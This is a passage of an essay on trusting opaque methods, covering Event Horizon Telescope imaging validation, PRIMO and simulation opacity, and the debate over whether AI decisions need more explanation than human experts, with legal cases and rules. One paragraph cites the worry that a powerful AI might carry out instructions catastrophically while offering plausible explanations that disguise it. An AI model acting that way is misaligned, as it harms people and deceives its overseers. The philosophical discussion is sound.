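Each $\chi^2_D$ measures how badly the image fits one kind of data, and each $S_R$ measures how strongly the image shows some preferred property, such as smoothness. The weights $\alpha_D$ and $\beta_R$ set the balance between these terms. This makes the preferences explicit, but somebody still has to choose the weights. Both methods also confine the image to a small area of sky, and the collaboration warns that choosing the wrong area can produce false structure.

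### How the collaboration made the M87* image

The collaboration first divided its imaging experts into four teams and forbade the teams to discuss their results with each other, or even which data looked unreliable. Two teams mostly used CLEAN and two used the newer methods. After seven weeks, all four submitted a ring about 40 microarcseconds across and brighter in the south. The rings differed in thickness and in how the brightness varied around them. The teams had also made different assumptions, and one put the source's total brightness at more than twice the value the others used.

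After this step, each team still relied on its own judgement but could not influence the others. Kinnebrook, the assistant at Greenwich, had apparently tried to bring his timings closer to Maskelyne's, whereas the separated teams could not adjust their results to match one another's. However, all the teams knew that theory predicted a ring, and separating them could not remove that expectation.

In the second step, the collaboration tried to rely less on expert judgement. It wrote scripts for three imaging programs and ran each with every combination of a range of settings, on the M87* data and on synthetic data. The scientists made the synthetic data by calculating what the telescopes would have recorded from each of the four shapes, including realistic errors. A combination passed if its images of M87* fitted the real data and its images of the four shapes were, on average, close enough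 to the originals.

| Program | Method | Combinations tried | Passed | Ring diameter (microarcseconds) | Ring width (microarcseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFMAP | CLEAN | 1,008 | 30 | 37–41 | 28–29 |
| eht-imaging | Regularised maximum likelihood | 37,500 | 1,572 | 39–41 | 16 |
| SMILI | Regularised maximum likelihood | 10,800 | 529 | 41–42 | 16 |

The diameters and widths are those of the best-scoring combination for each program on the four nights of observation.

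This resembles Cooke's method of weighting experts by questions with known answers. The collaboration chose its settings by their scores, not by anyone's sense of what looked right. People still chose the four shapes, the range of settings and the pass mark. The collaboration also allowed for an extra 10% error in the data when it judged DIFMAP, because DIFMAP's images otherwise tended to fail the test of fit. And it used the structure shared by the early images to guide where DIFMAP could place its points, so the second step depended partly on the first.

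The most obvious worry is that settings chosen on rings will produce a ring from any data. To test this, the collaboration left out one shape at a time, chose the settings using the other three, and tried to reconstruct the missing one. All three programs produced a disc from the disc's data, even though no disc had been used to choose the settings. They did less well on an image from a physical simulation of a black hole. The two newer programs found its ring, but DIFMAP, at its usual level of blurring, showed no prominent ring and gave a diameter of 26 ± 20 microarcseconds, compared with about 36 in the true image.

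Another check compared the corrections that images of two different sources implied for the same telescope. The telescope in Mexico had trouble pointing at M87*, so its data needed correcting. On the same nights, the telescopes also observed a bright quasar, whose image looks nothing like a ring. Apart from a few large jumps, the corrections from the two sources changed in broadly the same way over time, as they should if they reflect the telescope and not a mistake in the image.

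The collaboration then trusted each feature of the image only to the extent that it stayed the same when the methods changed. The ring's diameter hardly changed with the settings, but its width did, so the collaboration reported only that the width was no more than about 20 microarcseconds. It neither confirmed nor rejected the bright knots that appear on the ring. Doboszewski and Elder call such agreement between independent methods robustness. Robustness allowed the scientists to rely on their colleagues' trained judgement without a full account of that judgement, because they could see which results depended on whose choices.

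### Simulations that fail for unknown reasons

Scientists can't tell from an image alone how fast a black hole spins or how gas falls into it, so they compare the observations with simulations of hot, magnetised gas moving under strong gravity. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. V* (2023) describes the collaboration's simulations of Sagittarius A\*. The collaboration assumed in all of them that general relativity is correct, and started most of them with a doughnut of gas around the black hole.

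They also require a choice about electrons, which produce the light. The simulations give the energy of the gas as a whole but not the temperature of its electrons. The scientists therefore assign the ratio of ion temperature to electron temperature afterwards, with a formula:

$$R = R_{high}\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2+1} + \frac{1}{\beta^2+1}$$

Here $\beta$ is the gas pressure divided by the magnetic pressure, and the scientists try values of $R_{high}$ from 1 to 160. When $R_{high}$ is 160, the ions are about 2.6 times as hot as the electrons where $\beta$ is 0.1, and about 158 times as hot where $\beta$ is 10. This shifts the light away from the dense gas around the middle and towards the poles. The collaboration calls any such scheme an approximation, because the real energies depend on each particle's history.

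The collaboration tested the simulations against eleven observational constraints. Five came from the EHT's data on the size and shape of the source, four from other observations, and two from how much the source flickers. No standard simulation met all eleven, but two met the nine that did not involve flickering in every version of the code. The collaboration then tried variants with a tilted disc of gas, gas from the winds of nearby stars, or different electron energies. Six of these met all eleven at first, but each failed at least one when the scientists ran it for longer.

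Doboszewski and Elder argue that these simulations are opaque in the philosopher Eric Winsberg's sense, meaning that scientists cannot tell which features of the simulations explain their successes and failures. The physics may be incomplete, a measurement may be wrong, or the computation may not be accurate enough. For M87*, by contrast, a clear class of simulations reproduces what the telescopes observed.

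Some of this uncertainty would remain even if the simulations were easy to understand. If a one-line formula for the tides disagreed with a harbour's records, a scientist could not tell from the formula whether the gauge was faulty, but she could work out how much each term contributes to the prediction. Nobody can do this for the gas around Sagittarius A* without running new simulations, and changing one assumption may alter the effect of another. So opacity is part of the difficulty, but Doboszewski and Elder's examples also include ordinary doubts about the data.

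They add that this opacity affects only the interpretation of the images, because the imaging programs do not rely on the simulations. That is nearly true of M87*, where the collaboration tuned its programs on the four simple shapes. It is less clear for Sagittarius A*, where the collaboration used its library of simulated images to validate the programs. According to *An independent hybrid imaging of Sgr A* (2024), the collaboration also used simulations to decide how to weight data from this source, which changes within the hour.

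### How PRIMO fills the gaps

Machine learning can make the images themselves depend on simulations. Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2023), in *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO*, applied a program called PRIMO to the 2017 data. They trained it on more than 30,000 simulated images of black holes. PRIMO first finds components, patterns of light and dark that account for most of the differences among the training images. It then writes the new image as a sum of 20 of them:

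$$I = \sum_{n=1}^{20} a_n P_n$$

Here $P_n$ is a component and $a_n$ is its amount. PRIMO searches for the amounts, overall size and rotation that best fit the telescopes' data. Each component contains broad and fine stripes in fixed proportions, so the stripes the telescopes measured determine the ones they missed.

In the three-dot example, suppose that the middle dot is half as bright as the outer ones in every training image. The only image that fits both the measurements and this pattern is (2.4, 1.2, 2.4). If the training images are realistic, this is a much better guess than one based on a general preference for smooth images. But if the true image is (3, 0, 3), the guess is wrong, and the measurements can't reveal the error because the guess fits them perfectly.

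There is a good reason to take that risk. *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* (2022) points out that simulations predict steep changes in brightness near a black hole, so the usual preference for smooth images may be unsuitable. Using PRIMO, Medeiros and colleagues found a ring with a diameter of 41.5 ± 0.6 microarcseconds, in line with earlier results, and a width of 9.6 ± 0.5 microarcseconds, at most half the width reported before.

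The ring's size and width stayed much the same when the researchers changed the number of components or the total brightness. A faint extension at the bottom of the ring did change, and they warn that the data do not require it. In other tests, PRIMO recovered simulated black holes whose spin differed from those in its training set. It could also work with components learned from random blobs, though it then needed more components.

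PRIMO is not a neural network, and its calculation is fairly easy to follow. Doboszewski and Elder are concerned about the simulations it learned from. A program trained on simulations of Sagittarius A* would have learned from models that each disagree with at least one observation, and its users would not know which parts of the image to doubt. This would be true however easy the program was to follow, which is why they consider the opacity of the simulations more harmful than that of machine learning itself.

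### Four conditions for trusting an opaque method

The EHT has a practical reason to use faster methods. It did not publish its image from the 2018 data until 2024, and planned extensions would increase observing from about a week a year to about three months, and later to the whole year. Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting such a method.

1. The training data are varied enough to cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
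2. Scientists keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They test the method where they already have evidence from other sources before they use it to draw conclusions.
4. Its results agree with those of independent methods or other independent evidence.

A study of galaxies shows why training data matter. A network learned to estimate how much matter the universe contains from the properties of a single simulated galaxy, with an error of about 10%. When researchers trained it on one set of simulations and tested it on another, it failed. Nobody could easily identify what it had learned that was specific to the first set.

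The search for asteroids in old Hubble Space Telescope images was more successful. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and a network trained on their work found 2,487 other possible trails. Scientists then checked these and confirmed 1,701. They did not need to know how the network recognised a trail, because they could recognise one themselves.

Doboszewski and Elder think the first three conditions are enough when the EHT observes familiar sources at a familiar level of detail. Learning something new, such as finer detail in the ring, also requires meeting the fourth. If a method meets the relevant conditions, they see little reason to demand that it also be explainable. Their view is close to Durán's computational reliabilism but more useful to a working scientist because it specifies what to check.

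The conditions are still vague in places. For example, nobody has defined how varied the training data must be. Doboszewski and Elder consider the M87* programs a good example partly because they believe the training set included a full library of simulations, but the collaboration's paper lists only the four simple shapes, with a simulated image as a later test. The programs did well anyway, perhaps because the scientists also checked them in many other ways.

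### Where no independent method exists

PRIMO's narrow ring does not yet meet the fourth condition. The older programs can't measure the width that precisely, and PRIMO's training images used a mass for M87* that came partly from the 2019 analysis of the same data. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that scientists should not rely on detail finer than the telescopes can resolve. Medeiros and colleagues say they stayed within the telescopes' nominal resolution, but they agree that the data at that level are especially sparse.

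In *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope III* (2025), Janssen and colleagues used neural networks trained on simulations to estimate the spin of the black hole Sagittarius A* at about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. The networks also give an uncertainty range, but it is reliable only if the simulations are adequate. If all the simulations leave out the same physical process, the true spin could lie well outside that range.

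Scientists who follow the conditions would withhold trust in such cases, which is sensible. In 2022 researchers claimed to have found a much finer ring of light in the M87* data, and Doboszewski and Elder cite this as a bold claim that others could not reproduce. But the conditions then help least where a new method would be most valuable, and an explanation can provide some of the missing help. Because PRIMO's components are few and open to inspection, Medeiros and colleagues could compare the plausible range for the amount of each component before and after fitting. The data narrowed the range a great deal for the main components and much less for the later ones. This comparison shows how much of the image comes from the telescopes and how much from the training, though it does not prove that the ring is narrow.

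### Where the methods share an assumption

Even a small chance that all the methods share a flaw limits how much their agreement can prove. Suppose there is a probability $s$ that some shared assumption makes every method show a false ring. Otherwise, each of $n$ methods shows one independently with probability $e$. The probability that they all show a false ring is

$$P = s + (1-s)e^n$$

If $s$ is 2% and $e$ is 10%, this is 11.8% for one method and about 2.01% for four, and adding more methods would not bring it below 2%.

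Critics of the M87* image have made this kind of objection. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, reanalysed the public data and found a bright core and a jet, but no ring. They argue that the array had no pairs of telescopes at the right distance to measure stripes about 40 microarcseconds apart, and that this gap, combined with a very small image area, created a ring of that size. They report that even simulated data from a single point can produce a ring. In a 2024 follow-up with the same main title, they suggest that other groups' rings have the same origin.

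According to Miyoshi and colleagues in *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022), the EHT's scientists replied that four independent analyses had found the ring and that the ring remains when the image area changes. The four analyses are a weak answer by themselves, because they used data with the same gaps. The tests on known shapes are stronger evidence, because the synthetic data from the disc and the blobs had those gaps too, and the programs did not turn either shape into a ring.

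However, all four shapes were compact, so those tests could not show what happens when bright emission extends beyond the image area. The collaboration argues that such emission would have made the visibilities vary in ways that a small image could not fit. It also observed M87* again in 2018, with an additional telescope in Greenland, and found a ring of about the same size. If the ring were an artefact of gaps in the telescopes' coverage, the different gaps in 2018 should have produced a different artefact. Miyoshi and colleagues defend their own image only by its better fit to the data, and acknowledge that no earlier or independent observation showed the knots in it. On balance, the evidence for the M87* ring is much stronger than the case against it.

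The ring around Sagittarius A* has less support. The collaboration sorted its images into four groups, one of which showed no ring. *An independent hybrid imaging of Sgr A* found an elongated shape in the same data and again attributed the ring to the gaps.

Both sides in this dispute could argue about the image area and the missing distances because they knew how the imaging methods use them. Opaque methods would make this kind of argument harder. If five networks learned from the same library of simulations and all found a ring, a critic could object to the library, but she might not be able to tell what else the networks had in common. Doboszewski and Elder require scientists to show that their methods are independent. Scientists can do part of this by using different training data and different telescopes, but to rule out a shared shortcut they may need some idea of what each network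 relies on. Partial explanations therefore seem more useful than Doboszewski and Elder's conclusion suggests, even for scientists who care only about whether the result is right.

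## Whether machines should explain more than experts do

Hospitals employ radiologists who cannot fully explain their judgements, but official guidance tends to require fuller explanations of decisions made by machines. For example, transparency is one of the seven key requirements in the European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. Philosophers disagree about whether this double standard is justified when people and machines make the same decisions.

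### The case for a single standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human deciders can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, puts their reasoning in numbered form before he attacks it:

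1. Opaque AI deciders are at least as transparent as human deciders.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI be more transparent.
3. So the demand is a mistake.

The evidence that AI is at least as transparent as human experts comes from psychology. People explain their decisions afterwards, and experiments such as Nisbett and Wilson's suggest that these explanations often misstate the causes. Society lets judges and doctors decide anyway, and if that degree of transparency is acceptable in them, it should be acceptable in a machine.

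Hill's version is blunter than that of Zerilli and colleagues, who conclude only that some proposed regulations could set the bar higher than is necessary or helpful. They also draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to propose what kind of explanation machines should give. Dennett pointed out that people can explain a chess program's move by the currents in its chip, by its search procedure, or by saying that it wanted to protect its rook. He called the last of these the intentional stance. People justify their own actions this way, so Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should take the same form and leave out the system's "architectural innards".

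In a later paper, Zerilli added a test for such explanations, which is that they should let people predict a system's outputs at least as accurately as human deciders' explanations let people predict those deciders' decisions. The test is useful because nobody has to look inside the system or the person's mind to apply it. Peters, who discusses the proposal, knew of no experiment that had made this comparison as of 2022.

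### Reasons as commitments

Peters rejects the premise that opaque AI is always at least as transparent as people. He accepts that people often misdescribe the causes of their decisions, but argues that giving a reason also commits them to acting on it.

Suppose a recruiter rejects a candidate because she dislikes his accent, but sincerely says the reason was his inexperience. Her colleagues now expect her to count inexperience against other candidates. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, they will accuse her of inconsistency, so she has a motive to apply the reason she gave. Her statement was false about the first decision, but it may become a fairly good guide to later ones. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping.

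A separate explanation program such as LIME has no such effect on the model it describes. In Peters's example, such a program reports that a model relies on age when it actually relies on ethnicity, the kind of mistake Rudin warned about. The report stays wrong until a programmer notices, because the explanation program cannot make the model use age. Developers would seldom want it to, because they chose a complicated model for its accuracy and would lose some of that accuracy by forcing it to follow a short summary.

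Peters's evidence includes two follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiment with the switched photographs. In one, people who had defended a face they never chose kept picking that face when they later chose again between the same two. In the other, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate political statements and then misled some of them about which position they had supported. Many did not notice and defended the opposite view. The change in their attitudes was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

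These results show that people stick to a choice they have defended, but not that they go on to apply the *reason* they gave. Researchers could test this by showing new faces to a participant who had praised a woman's dark hair and seeing whether he now chose dark-haired women more often. Slovic's study offers some evidence against a strong effect. If stated reasons strongly affected conduct, people with long careers should describe their own judgements well, but the most experienced stockbrokers in the study were the worst at it. Peters could reply that brokers rarely have to defend their weights to anyone. He expects the effect to be strongest where colleagues check one another's reasons, as in medicine and the courts.

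The effect also doesn't help the candidate with the accent, who still has a false explanation of why he was rejected. Peters's argument mainly gives us reason to trust what people say about their future decisions. But he claims only that people are *sometimes* more transparent than machines, and one clear kind of case is enough to refute a premise about human deciders in general.

Peters adds that even an expert's unconscious habits can have a rational origin. A doctor may learn a diagnostic procedure step by step from teachers who had good reasons for it, practise it until it becomes automatic, and then forget the reasons. A network finds its correlations without this history. His account describes some medical training well, but it does not fit the chick sexers, who learned mostly by sorting birds and being corrected, much as a network does. He also concedes that people absorb prejudices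 the same way they absorb good habits.

### Whether language models keep to their stated reasons

Peters was writing about separate explanation programs, but a language model writes its own reasons, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. A stated reason can therefore influence what the model does later in the same conversation, as happened when researchers inserted reasons for avoiding Einstein into models' chains of thought.

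Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found an effect closer to human commitment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked models questions with two possible answers, gave them advice from another model, and then let them answer again. The models were less willing to change their first answer when they could see it than when the researchers had hidden it.

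The influence lasts only as long as the earlier text remains in the model's input. Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications and starts a new conversation for each one. The model might tell one applicant that two years in her current job is too short, then approve a similar applicant who has been in his job for six months. Unlike a loan officer, the model has no memory of what it told the first applicant and no colleague to point out the inconsistency.

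*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps people predict its answers to related questions. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The explanations were often poor predictors of the models' other answers, and the more plausible ones were no better. The models in that study are long out of date. The study also measured how well explanations described the models' existing behaviour, and didn't test whether giving an explanation changed what they did next. So there is some evidence that models keep to answers that are in their context, but neither study tests whether they later apply the reasons they have given.

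Developers could partly hold a model to the reasons it has given. A bank, for example, could store the model's stated reasons and include the relevant ones with each new application, or run pairs of similar applications and look for conflicts. Holding the model to its reasons would then depend on the bank, which would have to decide what to do when a decision conflicted with them.

### Unfamiliar failures

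Hill accepts that opaque AI may be as transparent as people are, but he doesn't think this makes it a mistake to demand more transparency. He thinks people can tolerate opacity in each other because they have a good idea of what it hides. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, and their hidden processes are much the same from one person to the next. AI systems change rapidly and differ in their training data and goals. In his view, how transparent a kind of decision-maker should be depends on how "stable, uniform, and safe" its hidden processes are.

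One of Hill's examples comes from Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who worry that a powerful AI could carry out its instructions in a catastrophic way that would never occur to a person, the standard illustration being an AI that turns the universe into paper clips. A plausible explanation after each decision would not reassure anyone with this worry, because it could disguise the process they fear. For readers who think this danger is remote, Hill's other example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are biased too, and suggest that compulsory software updates could do for machines what compulsory training does for professionals. Hill replies that machines may also discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. For instance, a program with no information about race could combine applicants' postcodes and universities in a way that amounts to sorting them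 by race.

Hill is right that AI systems vary widely as a class, but a single system can be more uniform than any profession. If 200 hospitals use the same network, they share one set of hidden tendencies, whereas their radiologists have hundreds. Shared tendencies are easier to study, because a fault found in one hospital is present in all of them, but they can also do more damage. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary rule becomes a serious wrong when it shuts someone out everywhere. For example, ten employers might each have a 20% chance of rejecting an applicant for an irrelevant reason. The chance that all ten reject her is 20% if they use the same program, but about one in ten million if their decisions are independent.

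Hill's argument also shows that AI needs more scrutiny, which could mean tests instead of explanations. But it is harder to know what to test for when AI's failures are unlike human ones, so his argument supports asking for some explanation, at least until people know AI systems as well as they know each other. He accepts that the difference could disappear if AI became slow to change and as predictable as people.

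### Faults in the design

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for machines in some situations, such as malfunctions. They suspect that whenever a technical detail makes an artefact fail, people need an explanation of its design to understand what it did.

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 illustrate the point, although the software involved was not a learned model. To repair the software, engineers needed to know that it relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. An explanation in Dennett's style, that the software "believed" the nose was too high and "wanted" to lower it, would have been true, but engineers could not have used it to repair anything.

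An explanation in terms of goals can also hide a fault. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient would cost, and less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. A doctor might have explained a low score by saying that the program judged the patient to be in less need, which would have hidden this fault. The researchers calculated that correcting it would raise the proportion of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They found the problem because they knew what the program had been trained to predict and could compare its scores with medical records.

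These cases probably do not justify a double standard. For people and machines alike, the right kind of explanation depends on what went wrong. When a pilot blacks out in flight, for example, doctors scan his brain and test his heart rather than rely only on the reasons he gives. However, engineers can often inspect and redesign a machine in ways that are impossible with a pilot.

Günther and Kasirzadeh mention, but do not develop, another possible reason to demand more explanation from machines. People, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive inspection. This is a simple and fairly strong reason to treat the two differently, because it holds even if they are equally opaque and equally reliable. Any interest in keeping a machine from being inspected belongs to its owners, who may want to protect trade secrets.

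### What a judge owes a defendant

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and a Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years, based partly on a high COMPAS score. Loomis appealed, arguing that nobody could tell him how the program had calculated the score because it was proprietary.

His complaint would matter even if the score were accurate. A judge owes a defendant due consideration, which means weighing the facts about him that bear on the sentence. If she relies on a score without knowing what went into it, she can't tell which of those facts it already reflects. Suppose she adds a year for his four earlier convictions and another for his high score. If the score is high mainly because of those convictions, she has counted them twice. If he has recently found a steady job, she doesn't know whether the score takes that into account, which is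 Meehl's problem of the professor with the broken leg.

To avoid these mistakes, the judge needs to know the inputs and roughly how much each one matters, which is much less than a full account of the computation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in 2016, partly because he could check the answers and public records the score was based on. The court also ruled that a score must not decide a sentence by itself, and that judges must receive written warnings about its limits.

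Human intuition can also prevent due consideration. A judge who is harsher to a defendant because of his manner, without realising it, has not properly weighed his case. The argument therefore supports a higher standard for machines only if judges can account for their decisions better than machines can. Judges have some advantage, because courts require a justification that other people can examine. US federal judges, for example, must state their reasons for a sentence in open court. An appeal court can overturn the sentence if those reasons are bad, regardless of how the judge actually reached the decision.

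### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The best-known argument for accepting opaque systems comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that doctors have always relied on treatments without understanding how they worked. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. They have used lithium for bipolar disorder even longer and still don't know exactly why it works. London thinks a doctor's first duty is to use what has been shown to help, and that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones could harm patients.

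Explanations can be a worse guide than trials. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The explanation was convincing because irregular beats were known to precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients died on the drugs and 26 on the placebo.

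London's comparison is persuasive for a network that has been through a trial of comparable quality, such as the Swedish one in breast cancer screening, but less so for one that developers have tested only on old records. A network's results also may not hold at another hospital or for its next version, whereas aspirin is the same molecule everywhere and acts on bodies that work in broadly the same way. His argument is therefore a good reason to accept an unexplained network on strong evidence, but that evidence may have to be gathered more often than for a drug.

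Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks the debate should compare machines with experts rather than with ordinary people. We expect ordinary people to explain important judgements in terms that most others can follow, but we don't expect this of experts. A patient would need similar training to fully understand her doctor's reasoning, and families leave their homes when meteorologists warn of a hurricane, even though they can't assess the forecast. Ross argues that such people act responsibly, and that their reliance on experts could be a model for using opaque AI. She regards transparency as largely a stand-in for trustworthiness, so other evidence of trustworthiness could replace it. She also warns that a strict demand for understanding would exclude AI from areas such as health and public safety, where it could do the most good.

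Her comparison shows that users don't need to understand a system, but it leaves open whether anyone else does. Duede's point about mathematicians applies here because trust in an expert can depend on whether other experts can check her reasoning. The comparison is therefore weakest for decisions that specialists normally have to defend to each other step by step.

### How well people think they understand each other

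Zerilli and colleagues suspected that the double standard arises because people overestimate how transparent human decision-making is. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner tested this in *The Human Black-Box* (2022). They used people's known tendency to believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it in detail.

In each of three experiments, about 400 people recruited online read about a decision made either by a person or by an algorithm. The tasks were estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending, assessing video interviews, and diagnosing from scans, which the human versions assigned to a judge, a recruiter and a radiologist. Participants rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half gave the rating straight away, and the other half first had to explain the process. The average ratings were as follows.

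| Decision | Person, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated straight away | Person, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Job interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who had not yet tried to explain how the decision was made thought they understood the human decider much better than the machine. Trying to explain it lowered their ratings of how well they understood both, but more so for the human. For decisions about the risk of reoffending, the gap between the two ratings shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19.

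Bonezzi and colleagues hypothesize that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does the same. In a further experiment with 400 participants, they told some that ordinary people find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending, and told the others that ordinary people find it very difficult. Participants rated their understanding before and after explaining. Among those told it was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, ratings fell by 0.48 and 0.91, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' confidence in their own method also correlated more strongly with their confidence about the judge (0.76) than about the algorithm (0.48).

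Another 400 people took part in an experiment on diagnosis. In the ordinary version, trying to explain how the diagnosis was made lowered participants' ratings of their own understanding by 1.06 points for the radiologist and 0.51 for the algorithm. When participants first described how they differed from the radiologist or algorithm, the drop for the radiologist was only 0.36, because they had claimed less understanding to begin with.

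This is good evidence that people overestimate how well they understand human deciders, and it supports the suspicion about where the double standard comes from. It doesn't show that the standard is wrong. The ratings measured confidence, and the experiments did not check whether anyone's account of a judge or an algorithm was correct. Imagining oneself in another person's place may be a reasonable way to understand them if they are similar to oneself, as Hill thinks people are. The participants were also laypeople, so the experiments did not test how well radiologists understand one another.

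Bonezzi and colleagues also claim that judges, recruiters and physicians have no obligation to explain how they decide. This is too strong, at least for judges. And if the low ratings after explaining are the accurate ones, a reader could equally conclude that people should be held to a higher standard of explanation, which would remove the double standard.

### What American courts ask of an expert

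Courts have had to decide how much explanation to require from experts who rely on experience. The leading American case is *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999). A tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan had blown out, and a passenger had died. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, inspected the tyre by sight and touch and blamed a manufacturing defect. His method was to look for four signs that the owner had misused the tyre, for example by driving with too little air in it, and to conclude that the tyre was defective if he found fewer than two. The Carmichaels' tyre was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures. It showed some of the four signs, but Carlson judged them too slight to count.

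The Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience, and that the trial judge was entitled to exclude Carlson's. The Court did not require every expert to have a scientific theory. For a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff, it suggested asking whether others in the field would accept his preparation. An expert must show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in ordinary practice. Nothing in the record showed that other tyre experts used Carlson's rule of two signs or could reliably make such fine distinctions by eye.

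Since 2000, the official note to Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony, has stated that a witness must explain how her experience leads to her conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how she applied it reliably to the facts. A radiologist could do this without listing every clue she uses. She could describe her training, the number of scans she has read, and how often biopsies proved her right.

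### A proposed rule for machine evidence

Rule 702 also covers an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly apply when a party presents a machine's output without an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. No rule of evidence directly prevents this testimony.

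In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would have required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the reliability requirements of Rule 702, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the objections. The American Association for Justice argued that the rule could make it harder to use routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Other critics thought that poorer parties could not afford the technical experts they would need.

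The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) responded in May with a revised draft, which refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

Under the draft note, a judge should usually find that a party has not shown a system to be reliable if nobody can explain its results. The note compares this with testimony based on experience, where the witness must also show how her method leads to a reliable conclusion. But it adds that a party may overcome the problem if an expert explains how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors.

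This is close to a single standard, since neither the tyre inspector nor the network has to reveal every step, and both need support from outside their own conclusions. The remaining difference is cross-examination. A lawyer can ask Carlson why a faint sign did not count, and the jury can watch him answer. The committee doubts that lawyers can challenge a machine's output as effectively, so it suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The research on self-reports is a reason not to overrate this difference, since a witness's fluent answer may not describe how she reached her opinion. Cross-examination can still expose a missing test or an inconsistent rule, even if the witness lacks perfect insight.

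The committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment, and the proposal has made little progress since. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that invited experts at a meeting on 15 October 2026 struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The draft's definition does not help much, because it covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which might include a short formula in a spreadsheet. On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect before mid-2029, even if officials revive it.

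### What Europeans can demand after an automated decision

European law starts from the rights of the person affected. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. She wanted to know how this had happened, and a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

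The court ruled in February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that the explanation must enable her to challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the firm must also explain any mismatch between the profile it used and the one it had shown CK. If the firm thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to an authority or a court, which will weigh both sides' interests.

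The ruling requires an explanation to be faithful and intelligible, but not complete, so it does not conflict with the proofs that short explanations must leave something out. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, it may be appropriate to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A firm can measure this even for an opaque network by changing one input and running it again.

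Suppose a contract requires a score of 60 and an applicant has 55. The firm finds that two more years at her present address would have added 8 points and a different postcode would have added 10. It can truthfully tell her that she would have passed if she had lived there longer, and she can check whether it has the right move-in date. But the firm could mention the address and omit the postcode, which she might have better grounds to challenge. The duty to disclose which data it used, and how, should limit such selection.

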